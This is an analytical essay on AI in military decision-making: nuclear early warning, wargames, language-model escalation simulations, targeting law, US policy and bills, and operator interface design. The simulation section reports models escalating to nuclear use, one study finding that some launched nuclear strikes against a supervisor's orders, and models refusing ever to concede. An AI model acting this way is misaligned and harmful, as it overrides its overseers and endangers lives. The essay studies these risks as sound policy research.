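Nuclear decisions allow the least time, and mistakes in them would do the most harm. A nuclear missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact, as Amoroso and colleagues note, so time pressure is inherent. Satellites first detect the heat of the missile's engines, and ground radars pick it up several minutes later, after it has risen above the horizon. In the time left, officers must decide whether the attack is real and reach a head of state, who must decide what to do.

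Governments have considered using AI to interpret the sensor data. Supporters hope it would make fewer errors and work faster, leaving leaders more time. These benefits would not require giving the software authority to launch.

Amoroso and colleagues doubt that the software would give a head of state more time to decide, because checking its answer may use up the time saved. Suppose software reduces the first assessment from eight minutes to one. If officers then spend seven minutes verifying the result, the head of state has no more time than before.

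Checking alarms matters more than a high accuracy rate suggests, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a system never misses an attack and raises a false alarm only once in ten years. If a real attack came once in a thousand years, there would be about 100 false alarms for every real one, so about 99 percent of alarms would be false. In a severe crisis, a real attack becomes more likely and each alarm is more credible, but leaders are also most ready to believe a false one.

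The best check on a missile warning is often a different kind of sensor, and faster computing cannot remove the delay this involves. Officers who want radar to confirm what a satellite detected have to wait until the missiles come into the radar's view.

The objection does not rule out early-warning AI that only flags possible false alarms to officers, for example by recognising sunlight on clouds or a failing sensor. Its mistakes could lead a country to dismiss a real attack, which would be terrible. But a country whose submarines can retaliate after it is hit does not have to launch on the first warning, so waiting is a smaller risk than starting a nuclear war by mistake.

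The best-known false alarm happened on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when a new satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. The computer rated the alarm's reliability as "highest". Petrov told his superiors that it was a malfunction, although he later said he had been far from certain. He reasoned that a real American attack would begin with far more than five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar did not confirm the launches. Investigators traced the alarm to sunlight reflected from high clouds.

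Petrov's job was to judge the warning and report it, and only leaders above him had the authority to retaliate. Retellings sometimes get this wrong. The Innovator's *The Rise Of Killer Machines* relays a version in which he "decided not to fire his missiles back". The leaders might also have doubted an attack with five missiles, so nobody can say that he alone prevented a war. But if he had confirmed the alarm, they would have had only a few minutes to consider it, at a time of unusual tension, three weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner.

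Petrov could say more than yes or no, and he knew things that were not on his screen. An officer who has only an AI summary of the sensor data might have neither advantage. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast said it is unclear what having a human in the loop means if all of that human's information comes from AI. People remember Petrov because he was right, so his case does not show how often other officers would have done the same.

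### War games with human players

Because machine-speed escalation has no historical record, researchers have used wargames to study it. An early example is the game in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Yuna Wong, who helped run the game, describes a scenario in which China dominated the region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all of them had AI and autonomous weapons.

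In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Wong recalls that the machines escalated in ways the humans "didn't expect and couldn't manage". The researchers had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anybody much caring, but people died in the game, and "the first time humans were killed, that really raised the temperature". Players also changed how much autonomy their weapons had to signal resolve. A commander can do this but a go/no-go operator can't, and an opponent may not be able to see a software setting.

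This was one exploratory game, and its designers also had to decide how the fictional machines would behave. It is therefore better evidence of how escalation might unfold than of how often it would happen.

A more recent game has the same limitation. Joshua Keating, a journalist, took part in a Hoover Institution exercise in the fall of 2025 and describes it in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026). Congressional-style staffers and China specialists met in Washington and played senior Chinese officers in a crisis over Taiwan. As scripted, an AI-enabled defensive system made the crisis escalate out of control, so the exercise could test how people respond to such an event but not whether it would happen.

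CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports less alarming results from a game designed as an experiment. In 2023, 29 players with at least ten years of national security experience each advised a fictional nuclear-armed country. Its rival threatened an ally, then struck the ally's bases, then attacked early-warning radars and satellites. CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups, only one of which knew how advanced the rival's AI was. In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24 diplomatic, economic, informational and military options.

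The two groups' choices did not differ significantly. More than 60 percent of players in each group combined several kinds of response, and none relied on military force alone. Those who did not know about the rival's AI wanted more diplomatic contact to clear up the uncertainty. CSIS concludes that AI is not inherently escalatory and that predictions of flash wars rest mainly on literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative games.

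That criticism of the earlier work is fair, but CSIS gave its human players time to talk and varied what they knew about a rival's AI. It did not let automated forces act before the players could respond, so it tested something else. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a fairly large difference.

### Simulations with language models

Other researchers have replaced the human players with language models, which can play many more games. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, summarise two early studies. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five models act as the leaders of invented countries, while another model generated the consequences of their decisions. All five tended to escalate at first, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but most of the models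 occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear weapons. In 2025 Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models and found that some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and that better reasoning did not prevent this.

Neither result shows whether people would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with more than a hundred national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed considerably with the scenario's details.

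The study that attracted the most attention in 2026 was *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), from King's College London. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. A random accident sometimes made the chosen action more extreme, and only the side that had the accident knew. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

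| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | Never |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | Twice, both through accidents |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | Once, by choice |

In 95 percent of the games the AI models played, at least one side reached the level of tactical (battlefield) nuclear use, and in 76 percent at least one threatened a strategic strike on the enemy's homeland. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. Models that de-escalated only reduced their violence, and none ever chose any of the eight concessions, which ranged from a minor one to surrender.

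*Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, King's College London's summary, describes the 95 percent as games with nuclear threats, a milder claim than Payne's. The difference may come partly from the scale. Payne counts every action at or above the level of tactical use, but some options above that level, such as a "Final Nuclear Warning", are threats. Some of the games may therefore have involved no nuclear explosion.

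GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost every one it played against another model. When games had a deadline, the median of the highest escalation level it reached in each game rose from 175 to 900, on a scale that ends at 1,000. Payne concludes that a model that looks safe in one setting may be dangerous in another. The deadline games also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not account for the whole change.

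The game's rules encouraged escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that conceded therefore lost territory and got no reward for keeping the peace. This probably explains some of the models' refusal to concede, but not all of their behaviour, since GPT-5.2 held back and lost under the same rules.

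### What a model's behaviour in a game predicts

Two later studies show how much a model's decision to launch nuclear weapons depends on the set-up. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models one decision in a board game. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons, and launching them guaranteed victory. The models were also told that their leaders expected them to win. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of runs in English and 17 percent in Japanese. When its side was already winning, it launched in 40 percent of the English runs. Adding an instruction to write out all its analysis in English raised this to 93 percent.

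*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found far more restraint. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, 76 of them about crises, and eight models answered each version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. The scenarios had no opponent and no score. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model.

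All three studies tested GPT-5.2. It launched in at least 93 percent of runs in every version of Touchent's board game, almost never recommended nuclear use in Jensen and colleagues' study, and never deliberately chose all-out war in Payne's games. Each result describes how GPT-5.2 responds to one set of rules and instructions, not its general propensity to start a nuclear war, and newer models may respond differently.

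For the same reason, these studies cannot predict how often a real crisis would turn nuclear. No government has announced that it will let a language model decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that games between models offer limited insight into real escalation. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, also accept that models may behave differently outside simulations. They worry more about a human working alongside a model, because it is hard to tell whether the model's fluent, confident answers are good.

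The simulations are useful for cases where a model drafts options and a person chooses. A model that proposes a nuclear threat in a fifth of crises puts that option in front of tired advisers who might not have raised it themselves. Its advice can also change by chance. In Jensen and colleagues' study, all five answers to the same question about a crisis agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of these questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two staff officers could ask the same model the same question and bring their commander conflicting recommendations. An adviser who sees only one answer can't tell that the model might have given a different one.

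### What can slow a crisis down

The strongest reason to expect restraint is that political leaders keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, all nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have promised in some form to keep humans in control of that decision. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the principle in November 2024. An exchange between drones cannot launch a nuclear missile if only a president can order it, but it can kill hundreds of sailors and disable part of an early-warning system, which makes it harder for the president to show restraint.

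Automation may also calm a crisis by keeping people out of danger. The Forge's *Autonomous and automated weapon systems and traditional dynamics conflict escalation* reports this argument but concludes that such systems make unintended escalation more likely. An incident in June 2019 supports the argument. Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike because killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. If a pilot had died, he might well have decided differently. RAND's players reacted in much the same way when the first people died. The calming effect therefore lasts only until people are killed.

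CSIS adds that better information can reduce the uncertainty that makes rivals fear the worst. It also expects software trained on past crises to usually predict that a new one will not lead to war, because most do not. This is plausible for a system that estimates probabilities from history. But Payne's models were also trained on a great deal of writing about the Cold War, and they still escalated when the game rewarded it.

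People communicate more slowly than AI systems act, but governments can set up channels for them in advance. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and the two governments set up a direct line the following year. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which countries would share information about their AI-enabled weapons. CNAS (2024) recommends similar measures for uncrewed American and Chinese craft, to keep a collision or stray shot from starting a larger fight.

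A line of communication between governments helps only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. In the earlier example, the two navies would already have had 10 exchanges by the time a call connected, even if that took only 10 minutes. Leaders have much more time to talk when strikes accumulate over several days, but they will use that time only if someone has noticed that the radars are running out.

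## What law and military policy require of the person who approves

The law of targeting applies to each attack separately and sets no limit on how many radars an army may destroy in a night. Most of its rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but its core rules on attacks are also customary law, which binds every state.

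### Three duties, and who holds them

Under the duty of distinction, a force may attack only enemy fighters, civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage at the time. When in doubt, attackers must presume that a person is a civilian and that a school or house is not in military use. The Pentagon long resisted this presumption, but since 2023 it has told commanders in its law of war manual to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

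Proportionality, the ban on excessive civilian harm, applies even when the target is lawful. Attackers may weigh that harm only against a "concrete and direct" military advantage.

The duty to take precautions falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is lawful, and choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least, though the United States has said this last rule is not customary law.

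Some states wanted to limit these duties to senior officers. Switzerland at first accepted them only for commanders of battalions and larger units, but later dropped the restriction. Britain declared that the duty to cancel an attack applies only to people with the authority and practical possibility to do so. A go/no-go operator whose approval launches a missile decides upon an attack in any ordinary sense of the words. The commander who ordered the campaign and the staff who planned it still have the same duties.

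Britain also defined "feasible" as "practicable or practically possible, taking into account all circumstances ruling at the time". A crew with ten seconds before a missile lands can therefore lawfully check less than a staff with a week. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish between inherent and induced time pressure. The distinction matters here because a commander who created the shortage of time can hardly use it as an excuse for skipping a check.

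No treaty gives a percentage for how sure an attacker must be. In the *Galić* case (2003), judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia assessed proportionality by asking what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected. Under a test like that, whether a confidence score of 87 percent permits a strike depends on what the score measures and what else the attacker could have found out.

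### One approval, step by step

The go/no-go operator in the warehouse example had a six-minute-old image of a truck, the label "rocket launcher", a score and two buttons. The operator first had to establish that the truck was a military objective. Verifying the label required comparing it with other information, but the operator had only the image from which the software had produced it. Getting a newer image was feasible for the force, because a surveillance drone was overhead, but not for the operator, who had no way to request one.

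The law is better read as requiring whoever plans the process to make verification possible. If feasibility depended only on what the operator's screen allows, an army could reduce its legal duties by building a worse screen. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign for the tribunal's prosecutor similarly wrote that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and direct their forces to use the available technical means to identify targets.

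To apply the proportionality rule, the operator next needs an estimate of who is near the truck and what the missile will do to them. The operator can't get this from the image alone, because the minibus arrived after it was taken. If a colleague has made the estimate, the operator may rely on it, as Ekelhof's F-16 pilot relied on checks made before take-off. Otherwise, nobody has applied the rule to this strike. The score can't replace the estimate, because it measures only how much the load resembles a launcher.

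The operator can't take the remaining precautions either. The screen has no controls for waiting until the minibus leaves or for choosing a smaller weapon. The operator also can't pick a less harmful target that the software has left out, such as the half-hidden launcher in an empty field. The duty to cancel begins when a problem "becomes apparent", but an operator who can't see the target learns nothing more about it after approval.

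The law requires an operator to reject a target if they cannot verify it and have no reason to think anyone else did. The operator can always do this, though a superior who wants thirty proposals cleared within the hour may not tolerate it if the operator rejects them all.

### How the rules apply to Gaza and Minab

No court is known to have ruled on Lavender. Lawyers who have written about it disagree more about the facts than about the rules. Human Rights Watch concluded in 2024 that Israel's digital tools in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations and may lead to violations of the rules on distinction and precautions. UN human rights experts made their April 2024 condemnation of the practice conditional on the reports being true. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, analysed Lavender for West Point's Lieber Institute. He started from the premise that no rule bans such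 systems in themselves, so their legality depends on how people use them.

All of these views could be correct. If the six officers' account is accurate, the practice is very hard to defend. Checking a sample does not verify any particular name, and because most of the time pressure was induced, a longer check was feasible by almost any definition. If analysts instead examined each target independently, as the Israeli military says its directives require, most of this objection no longer applies.

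A second legal problem is who counts as a lawful target. The ICRC considers a member of an armed group targetable at any time only if that person has a continuous combat function. Other lawyers, and the United States, accept a broader test based on membership. The army's broad definition of a Hamas operative put police officers and civil defence workers on the list, so a reviewer who applied it perfectly would approve them even though they would usually be civilians under the ICRC's test.

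Nobody disputes that the school in Minab was a civilian object. The legal issue is whether the strike's planners did everything feasible to find that out. They had years to check, and newer satellite images existed, so on the published facts it is hard to see how the force as a whole met that standard.

Whether any individual broke the law is a separate question. After the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the committee advising the prosecutor found that the aircrew bore no responsibility for being given the wrong target. It also thought senior leaders should not be held criminally responsible, because another agency had supplied the wrong information. The United States still paid China $28 million for the building and paid the victims and their families $4.5 million. By the committee's reasoning, a final approver in the Minab strike who honestly trusted the record would probably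 not be a war criminal. A commander who bypassed a warning that the record was out of date would have a much weaker defence.

### Directive 3000.09 and the software it leaves out

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons adds less to these duties than people often assume. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats said at the UN talks in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term because no single level suits every weapon and situation. An officer can also exercise this judgement early, when deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. An officer who switches an air defence battery to automatic mode can therefore meet the standard without looking at any particular target.

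The directive also calls for realistic testing, trained operators and controls that those operators can understand. A weapon that cannot stay within the time and area its commander intended must stop or get further input from its operator. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks.

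Targeting software avoids most of this in two ways. First, the directive applies to weapon systems, and a program such as Maven that only proposes targets is not one. Second, a weapon whose own software finds, tracks and prioritises targets still counts as semi-autonomous as long as an operator selects which ones to engage, and semi-autonomous weapons generally don't need the senior review. Adding an approve button can therefore move a weapon into the category with less scrutiny, even if the person pressing it has no way to check the targets.

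Other rules do apply to Maven, including the law of war and the Pentagon's policies on reducing civilian harm. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that those policies formally remain in force, but that the resources for carrying them out have shrunk drastically since early 2025.

### Attempts in Congress to close the gap

Several members of Congress tried to extend the rules in 2026. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that lawmakers were concerned about AI generating target lists and operational plans, which the directive does not cover.

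The *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, a bill from Representative Don Beyer in the U.S. House, would impose the most concrete duty on the person approving a target. For five years after enactment, a commander or operator would have to verify each target using "a secondary source or data that is not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". The bill covers any use of force "involving" an autonomous weapon or an AI-enabled system, which would probably include a strike planned with Maven.

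This would have forced a reviewer in the warehouse example to find evidence besides the classifier's label. It would probably not have saved the school in Minab, because the entry in the target database was a human product, and so was the seven-year-old picture, in that no AI had generated it. The bill does not require the second source to be recent or independent of the first. "Not exclusively" is also easy to satisfy. An AI summary that an analyst has lightly edited might pass, and so might the quick check that a name on Lavender's list belonged to a man.

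Beyer's bill would also require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses. Because of the "or", a supervisor on the loop would be enough. The bill exempts missile defence and other systems designed to intercept weapons used against the United States or its forces. That is sensible for C-RAM firing at mortar shells, but the exemption depends on a system's purpose, not on what it shoots at, so Patriot, a missile defence system, would be exempt even if it fired at something other than an incoming weapon.

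After a year, the defence secretary would have to report how far the procedures had prevented or delayed the use of force. The bill does not require the secretary to report how many wrong targets the second source had exposed, so Congress would learn very little about what the rule had achieved.

The Senate Armed Services Committee took a broader approach in its version of the annual defence bill. According to Just Security, one section covers both autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting, and requires them to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". By the section's definition, people have this responsibility if they can oversee the system's use of force, step in or stop it, keep it within the law, and understand the circumstances of the operation. The phrase also appears in the title of the *Ultimate Human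 Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which Mark Kelly introduced in the U.S. Senate in June.

The definition suits supervised weapons better than software that someone consults. Maven does not use force, so its operator can terminate only the proposal. The duty to understand the context would help more, if the Pentagon interpreted it as a right to see the evidence and the alternatives. The committee also wanted training in questioning and overriding AI outputs, testing under realistic conditions, and a repository of failures. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that systems would also have to keep records of target selection data and logic, which investigators could examine. According to the same article, the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and the office meant to do the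 testing faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

The House bill would require the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09 so that it covers AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force". That wording includes decision-support systems, which the current directive leaves out. The summary in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* lists what the revised policy must address, including approval, testing, human involvement, auditability and "rapid revalidation". The Pentagon would decide what each of these means in practice.

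None of this is law yet. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December, based on its own June version and the bill that the House passed in July, but both chambers still have to pass it and the president has to sign it. The safeguards quoted above come from those earlier versions, and Just Security said in July that at least some of them were highly likely to become law. The negotiated bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, also promotes autonomy, with sections on autonomous defences against small drones and on autonomy requirements for uncrewed vessels.

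### Limits set by contract

While Congress debated, Anthropic had already tried to set limits through its terms on the military's use of Claude for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In February 2026 the Pentagon insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused to drop the limits, the department designated the company a supply chain risk and signed a contract with its competitor OpenAI. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

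The Pentagon's principle, that elected governments rather than companies should decide how a military fights, was reasonable. Anthropic replied that current models are not reliable enough to run weapons without a human, and a supplier may know that better than its customer. But even if the Pentagon had fully accepted Anthropic's terms, little would have changed for the person approving strikes, because the terms covered weapons that act without a human, not the document summaries that Claude reportedly produced for people using Maven.

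OpenAI published language from its own agreement that bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The agreement therefore requires no more human control than those rules do. If the relevant policy is Directive 3000.09, the standard is flexible, and the directive does not address software that proposes targets.

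A company's contract terms can stop the military from using its model for a task, but the military can give the task to a competitor's model unless that competitor also refuses. In June the Pentagon's chief AI officer stated in a sworn declaration, which Just Security quotes, that a government version of xAI's Grok had contributed to Maven workflows used to deploy "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours", or about one target every three minutes.

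### What states agreed in Geneva

International rules could in principle bind every supplier and every army. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text, and that governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The talks require consensus, so a single government can block a result.

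Decision-support systems probably fall outside the definition of autonomous weapons that delegates had been drafting. The draft covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without a human user intervening in those tasks. When an operator makes the go/no-go decision, a human does intervene, at least formally, between selection and engagement. Delegates could close that gap by specifying that approval counts as intervention only if the person was able to judge the target. Without such a clause, a state could comply with a ban on autonomous weapons by having an operator approve targets that the operator cannot judge.

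The United States launched a political declaration on military AI in 2023, and dozens of states have endorsed it. The declaration explicitly covers decision-support systems. It calls for training people to understand a system's limits and for reducing the risk of automation bias, but it is not legally binding.

### Who answers for a wrong approval

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how people may blame an accident on a human who had little control over the automated system involved. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but in a moral crumple zone the human takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of an Air France airliner, whose pilots suddenly had to take over after the autopilot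 lost its speed readings.

A go/no-go operator is an obvious candidate for blame, because the records will show that this person approved the strike but may omit the threshold, the old image and the missing alternatives. The Navy first blamed the crew for the collision of the USS John S. McCain, which fits Elish's account well.

Military practice does not always follow this pattern, and it may be more likely that nobody is held responsible for a wrong approval. Central Command found no negligence by the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. After an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, killing 42 people, the military disciplined 16 personnel administratively but prosecuted none, because it found they had not known the building was a hospital.

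The law can leave no person or company liable for a mistaken strike. War crimes generally require intent, or at least recklessness, so an honest mistake generally isn't one. A commander is responsible for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates, but if the subordinate made an honest mistake, there was no crime to prevent or punish. American courts largely shield contractors who build equipment to the government's specifications. The state itself still owes reparation for a violation, but governments often prefer to make voluntary payments without admitting a violation.

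Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require a designated commander to be accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. This would make it harder for everyone involved to avoid responsibility. But a commander who lacked the means to find an error would become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone," a person blamed for a system's failure that they had little control over.

Part of the difficulty is that lawmakers rarely specify what purpose the human should serve. DiNapoli borrows the nine roles from *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price. The last column of the table below applies them to the go/no-go operator at the warehouse.

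| Role | What the human is there to do | How far the operator can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors and bias, and allow for unusual circumstances | Barely, with only the software's data |
| Resilience | Stop the system or take over when it fails | Can refuse new strikes but not recall an approved one |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make the decision legitimate | Can cite only a label and a score |
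| Dignitary | Treat the people affected as people | Only by really considering who is there |
| Accountability | Bear legal or moral responsibility | Fully, on paper |
| Stand-in | Show that a human is involved | Fully |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Less with every faster approval |
| Warm body | Keep a job for a human | Fully |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | Not for the people under attack |

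The operator performs best in roles that only require someone to be present. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state which roles they intend, because a human placed in a system for one role may be badly equipped for another. Beyer's bill mixes at least three roles. Identifying the responsible commander serves accountability. Requiring "oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" may produce only a stand-in. The second-source requirement is meant to make the human a corrector, and it is the only one of the three that changes what the operator has to know.

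### Whether existing law is enough

The United States has long argued in the UN talks that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons. The same argument applies to software that proposes targets. The legal duties apply to people and attacks, whatever tool produced the target, and standards such as "feasible" and "excessive" can be fitted to the circumstances better than a fixed number can. A minimum review of ten minutes would be far too long for an incoming rocket and might be far too short for a building in a city. A reviewer could also evade the minimum by leaving the proposal open, without examining it, until the time was up.

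Those who want a firmer standard point out that investigators apply the flexible terms after the event, and usually belong to the military that carried out the strike and holds the evidence. The standard can also weaken over time. If every reviewer in an army gets 72 seconds per target, a 72-second check starts to look like what a reasonable reviewer does. Bode and Watts argue that decades of automated air defence lowered expectations of its operators in a similar way. According to Just Security, none of the Senate proposals settles how much time, information and independence an operator needs.

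Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill came closest to setting a measurable test. It would ban autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgement, but let the defence secretary waive the ban in extraordinary circumstances if the system's error rate was no higher than that of trained human operators. The Senate committee kept the ban but dropped the waiver.

Requiring a system to have a lower error rate than human staff is useful, but it ignores volume. A system that gets 4 percent of 1,000 daily targets wrong would pass against a staff that gets 5 percent of 100 wrong, even though it makes 40 mistakes a day and the staff makes 5. The requirement also tests only the machine's accuracy, not whether the person approving its targets could have caught its mistakes.

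Existing law is adequate for condemning a 20-second approval when the operator had time for a longer review, but it is much less useful for detecting such approvals or for telling operators beforehand how much review is enough. Measurable minimums could help with targets that are not urgent, while the general standard would still apply to air defence crews. For example, a rule against striking a fixed building based on imagery more than 90 days old would have required a new picture of the school in Minab. The reviewer would still have to examine the picture properly, because even a recent one can mislead, but an inspector could confirm its date from the strike file without judging what was reasonable.

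## Designs that give the operator more control, and the case for control at other stages

An operator can follow a rule against old imagery only if the screen shows when each picture was taken and the procedure lets the operator wait for a newer one. Many proposals therefore start with the screen and the procedure. Talbert offers the most specific set and admits that each measure has a drawback, but reports no trials with targeting staff, so most of the evidence comes from laboratories, clinics and airports.

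### Judging before the score appears

Talbert proposes showing the analyst the software's recommendation but hiding its confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgement. The operator in the warehouse example would have had to look at the load before learning that the software was 87 percent confident. Hiding the score at first counters anchoring and adds a few seconds per target.

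However, it leaves the label on the screen, which is probably the stronger anchor. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a study of AI models that build and test software, recommends that reviewers record a judgement before they see the machine's recommendation. In targeting, that would mean showing the reviewer the truck without a label and asking what it carries. But if reviewers see only trucks that the software has flagged, removing the label hides very little. The unit would have to mix in pictures of ordinary trucks, and if these made up half the total, each reviewer would have twice as many pictures to examine.

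Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing. They began in fields such as medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, might have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the obvious one. The evidence for them is decent but uneven. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that they reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make a single decision. But three such measures failed in an experiment where 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. This is a bad sign for targeting, because judging whether a man is a fighter also requires inferring something hidden from incomplete evidence.

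Explaining the software's answer is a popular alternative. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. An outline around the tubes on the truck might therefore help, but a page of text about the model's reasoning probably would not. Operators may also lose little if the score is hidden, since *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the benefits of showing confidence scores, and of training, as inconsistent.

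If the screen does show a score, a designer could give both the probability that the target is hostile and the probability that it is not. Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Modern War Institute, points out that an operator may react differently to a 95 percent probability that a target is hostile than to a one-in-twenty chance that it is not.

### Giving reasons and raising doubts

Talbert also wants the person authorising a strike to state in one sentence why this target meets the criteria at this moment. If they can't, the authorisation pauses. The requirement is meant to interrupt approval by habit. If each sentence takes 15 seconds, an operator with thirty proposals in an hour would spend seven and a half minutes of it stating reasons.

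An operator required to write a sentence could just repeat the system's output, "rocket launcher, 87 percent." Talbert expects such workarounds and warns that people may comply as a ritual. A better question would make the operator argue against the system's suggestion. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on an AI's suggestions when they had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong. At the warehouse, the operator could be asked what else the load might be and what rules that out. An honest operator would have answered that it might be pipes and that nothing in the picture ruled them out. The 2026 paper also notes that stricter forcing measures improved decisions but made the tools less pleasant to use, which gives busy people a reason to evade them.

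Talbert's easiest proposal to implement is to make questioning a target as easy as approving it. If questioning takes five clicks and approving takes one, people will mostly approve. The fix needs only a software change, but somebody then has to answer the questions. If reviewers question 100 of 1,000 proposals and each answer takes an analyst ten minutes, that adds almost 17 hours of work. A commander who doesn't provide those hours will soon want fewer questions. Talbert also concedes that no interface can protect reviewers' judgement if their organisation punishes them for exercising it.

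For targets that turn up at short notice, American forces already normally have one person find the target and another authorise the strike. Talbert wants to keep that separation when software finds the target. Small units that cannot spare two people could use a short break or a second check instead. Separating the roles takes staff and time, and as Minab showed, a second person adds little unless they look at something the first person did not.

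### Rival explanations and fresh data

None of these measures helps with a target or an explanation that the software never shows. Talbert therefore thinks that military doctrine must specify when a system has to show competing hypotheses, alternative targets or its own uncertainty, even if this slows the process. Under such a rule, the screen in the warehouse case would have listed "pipes or timber" below "rocket launcher".

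A short list of alternatives may be enough. A longer one takes more time to read, and the software still has to cut it off somewhere. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* mentions a finding that in certain tasks, people working with a system were more accurate when they could choose only from the answers it proposed. That can help only if those answers usually include the right one. A classifier with no category for irrigation equipment will never list it, even if the doctrine requires many alternatives.

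The case for fresh, independent data is stronger, because it can reveal mistakes that rearranging the old data would not. A designer could keep the approve button locked until somebody attached a recent image from a different sensor. "Recent" might mean two minutes for a truck beside a road and several weeks for a naval base. This requirement would be stricter than the second-source rule proposed in Congress.

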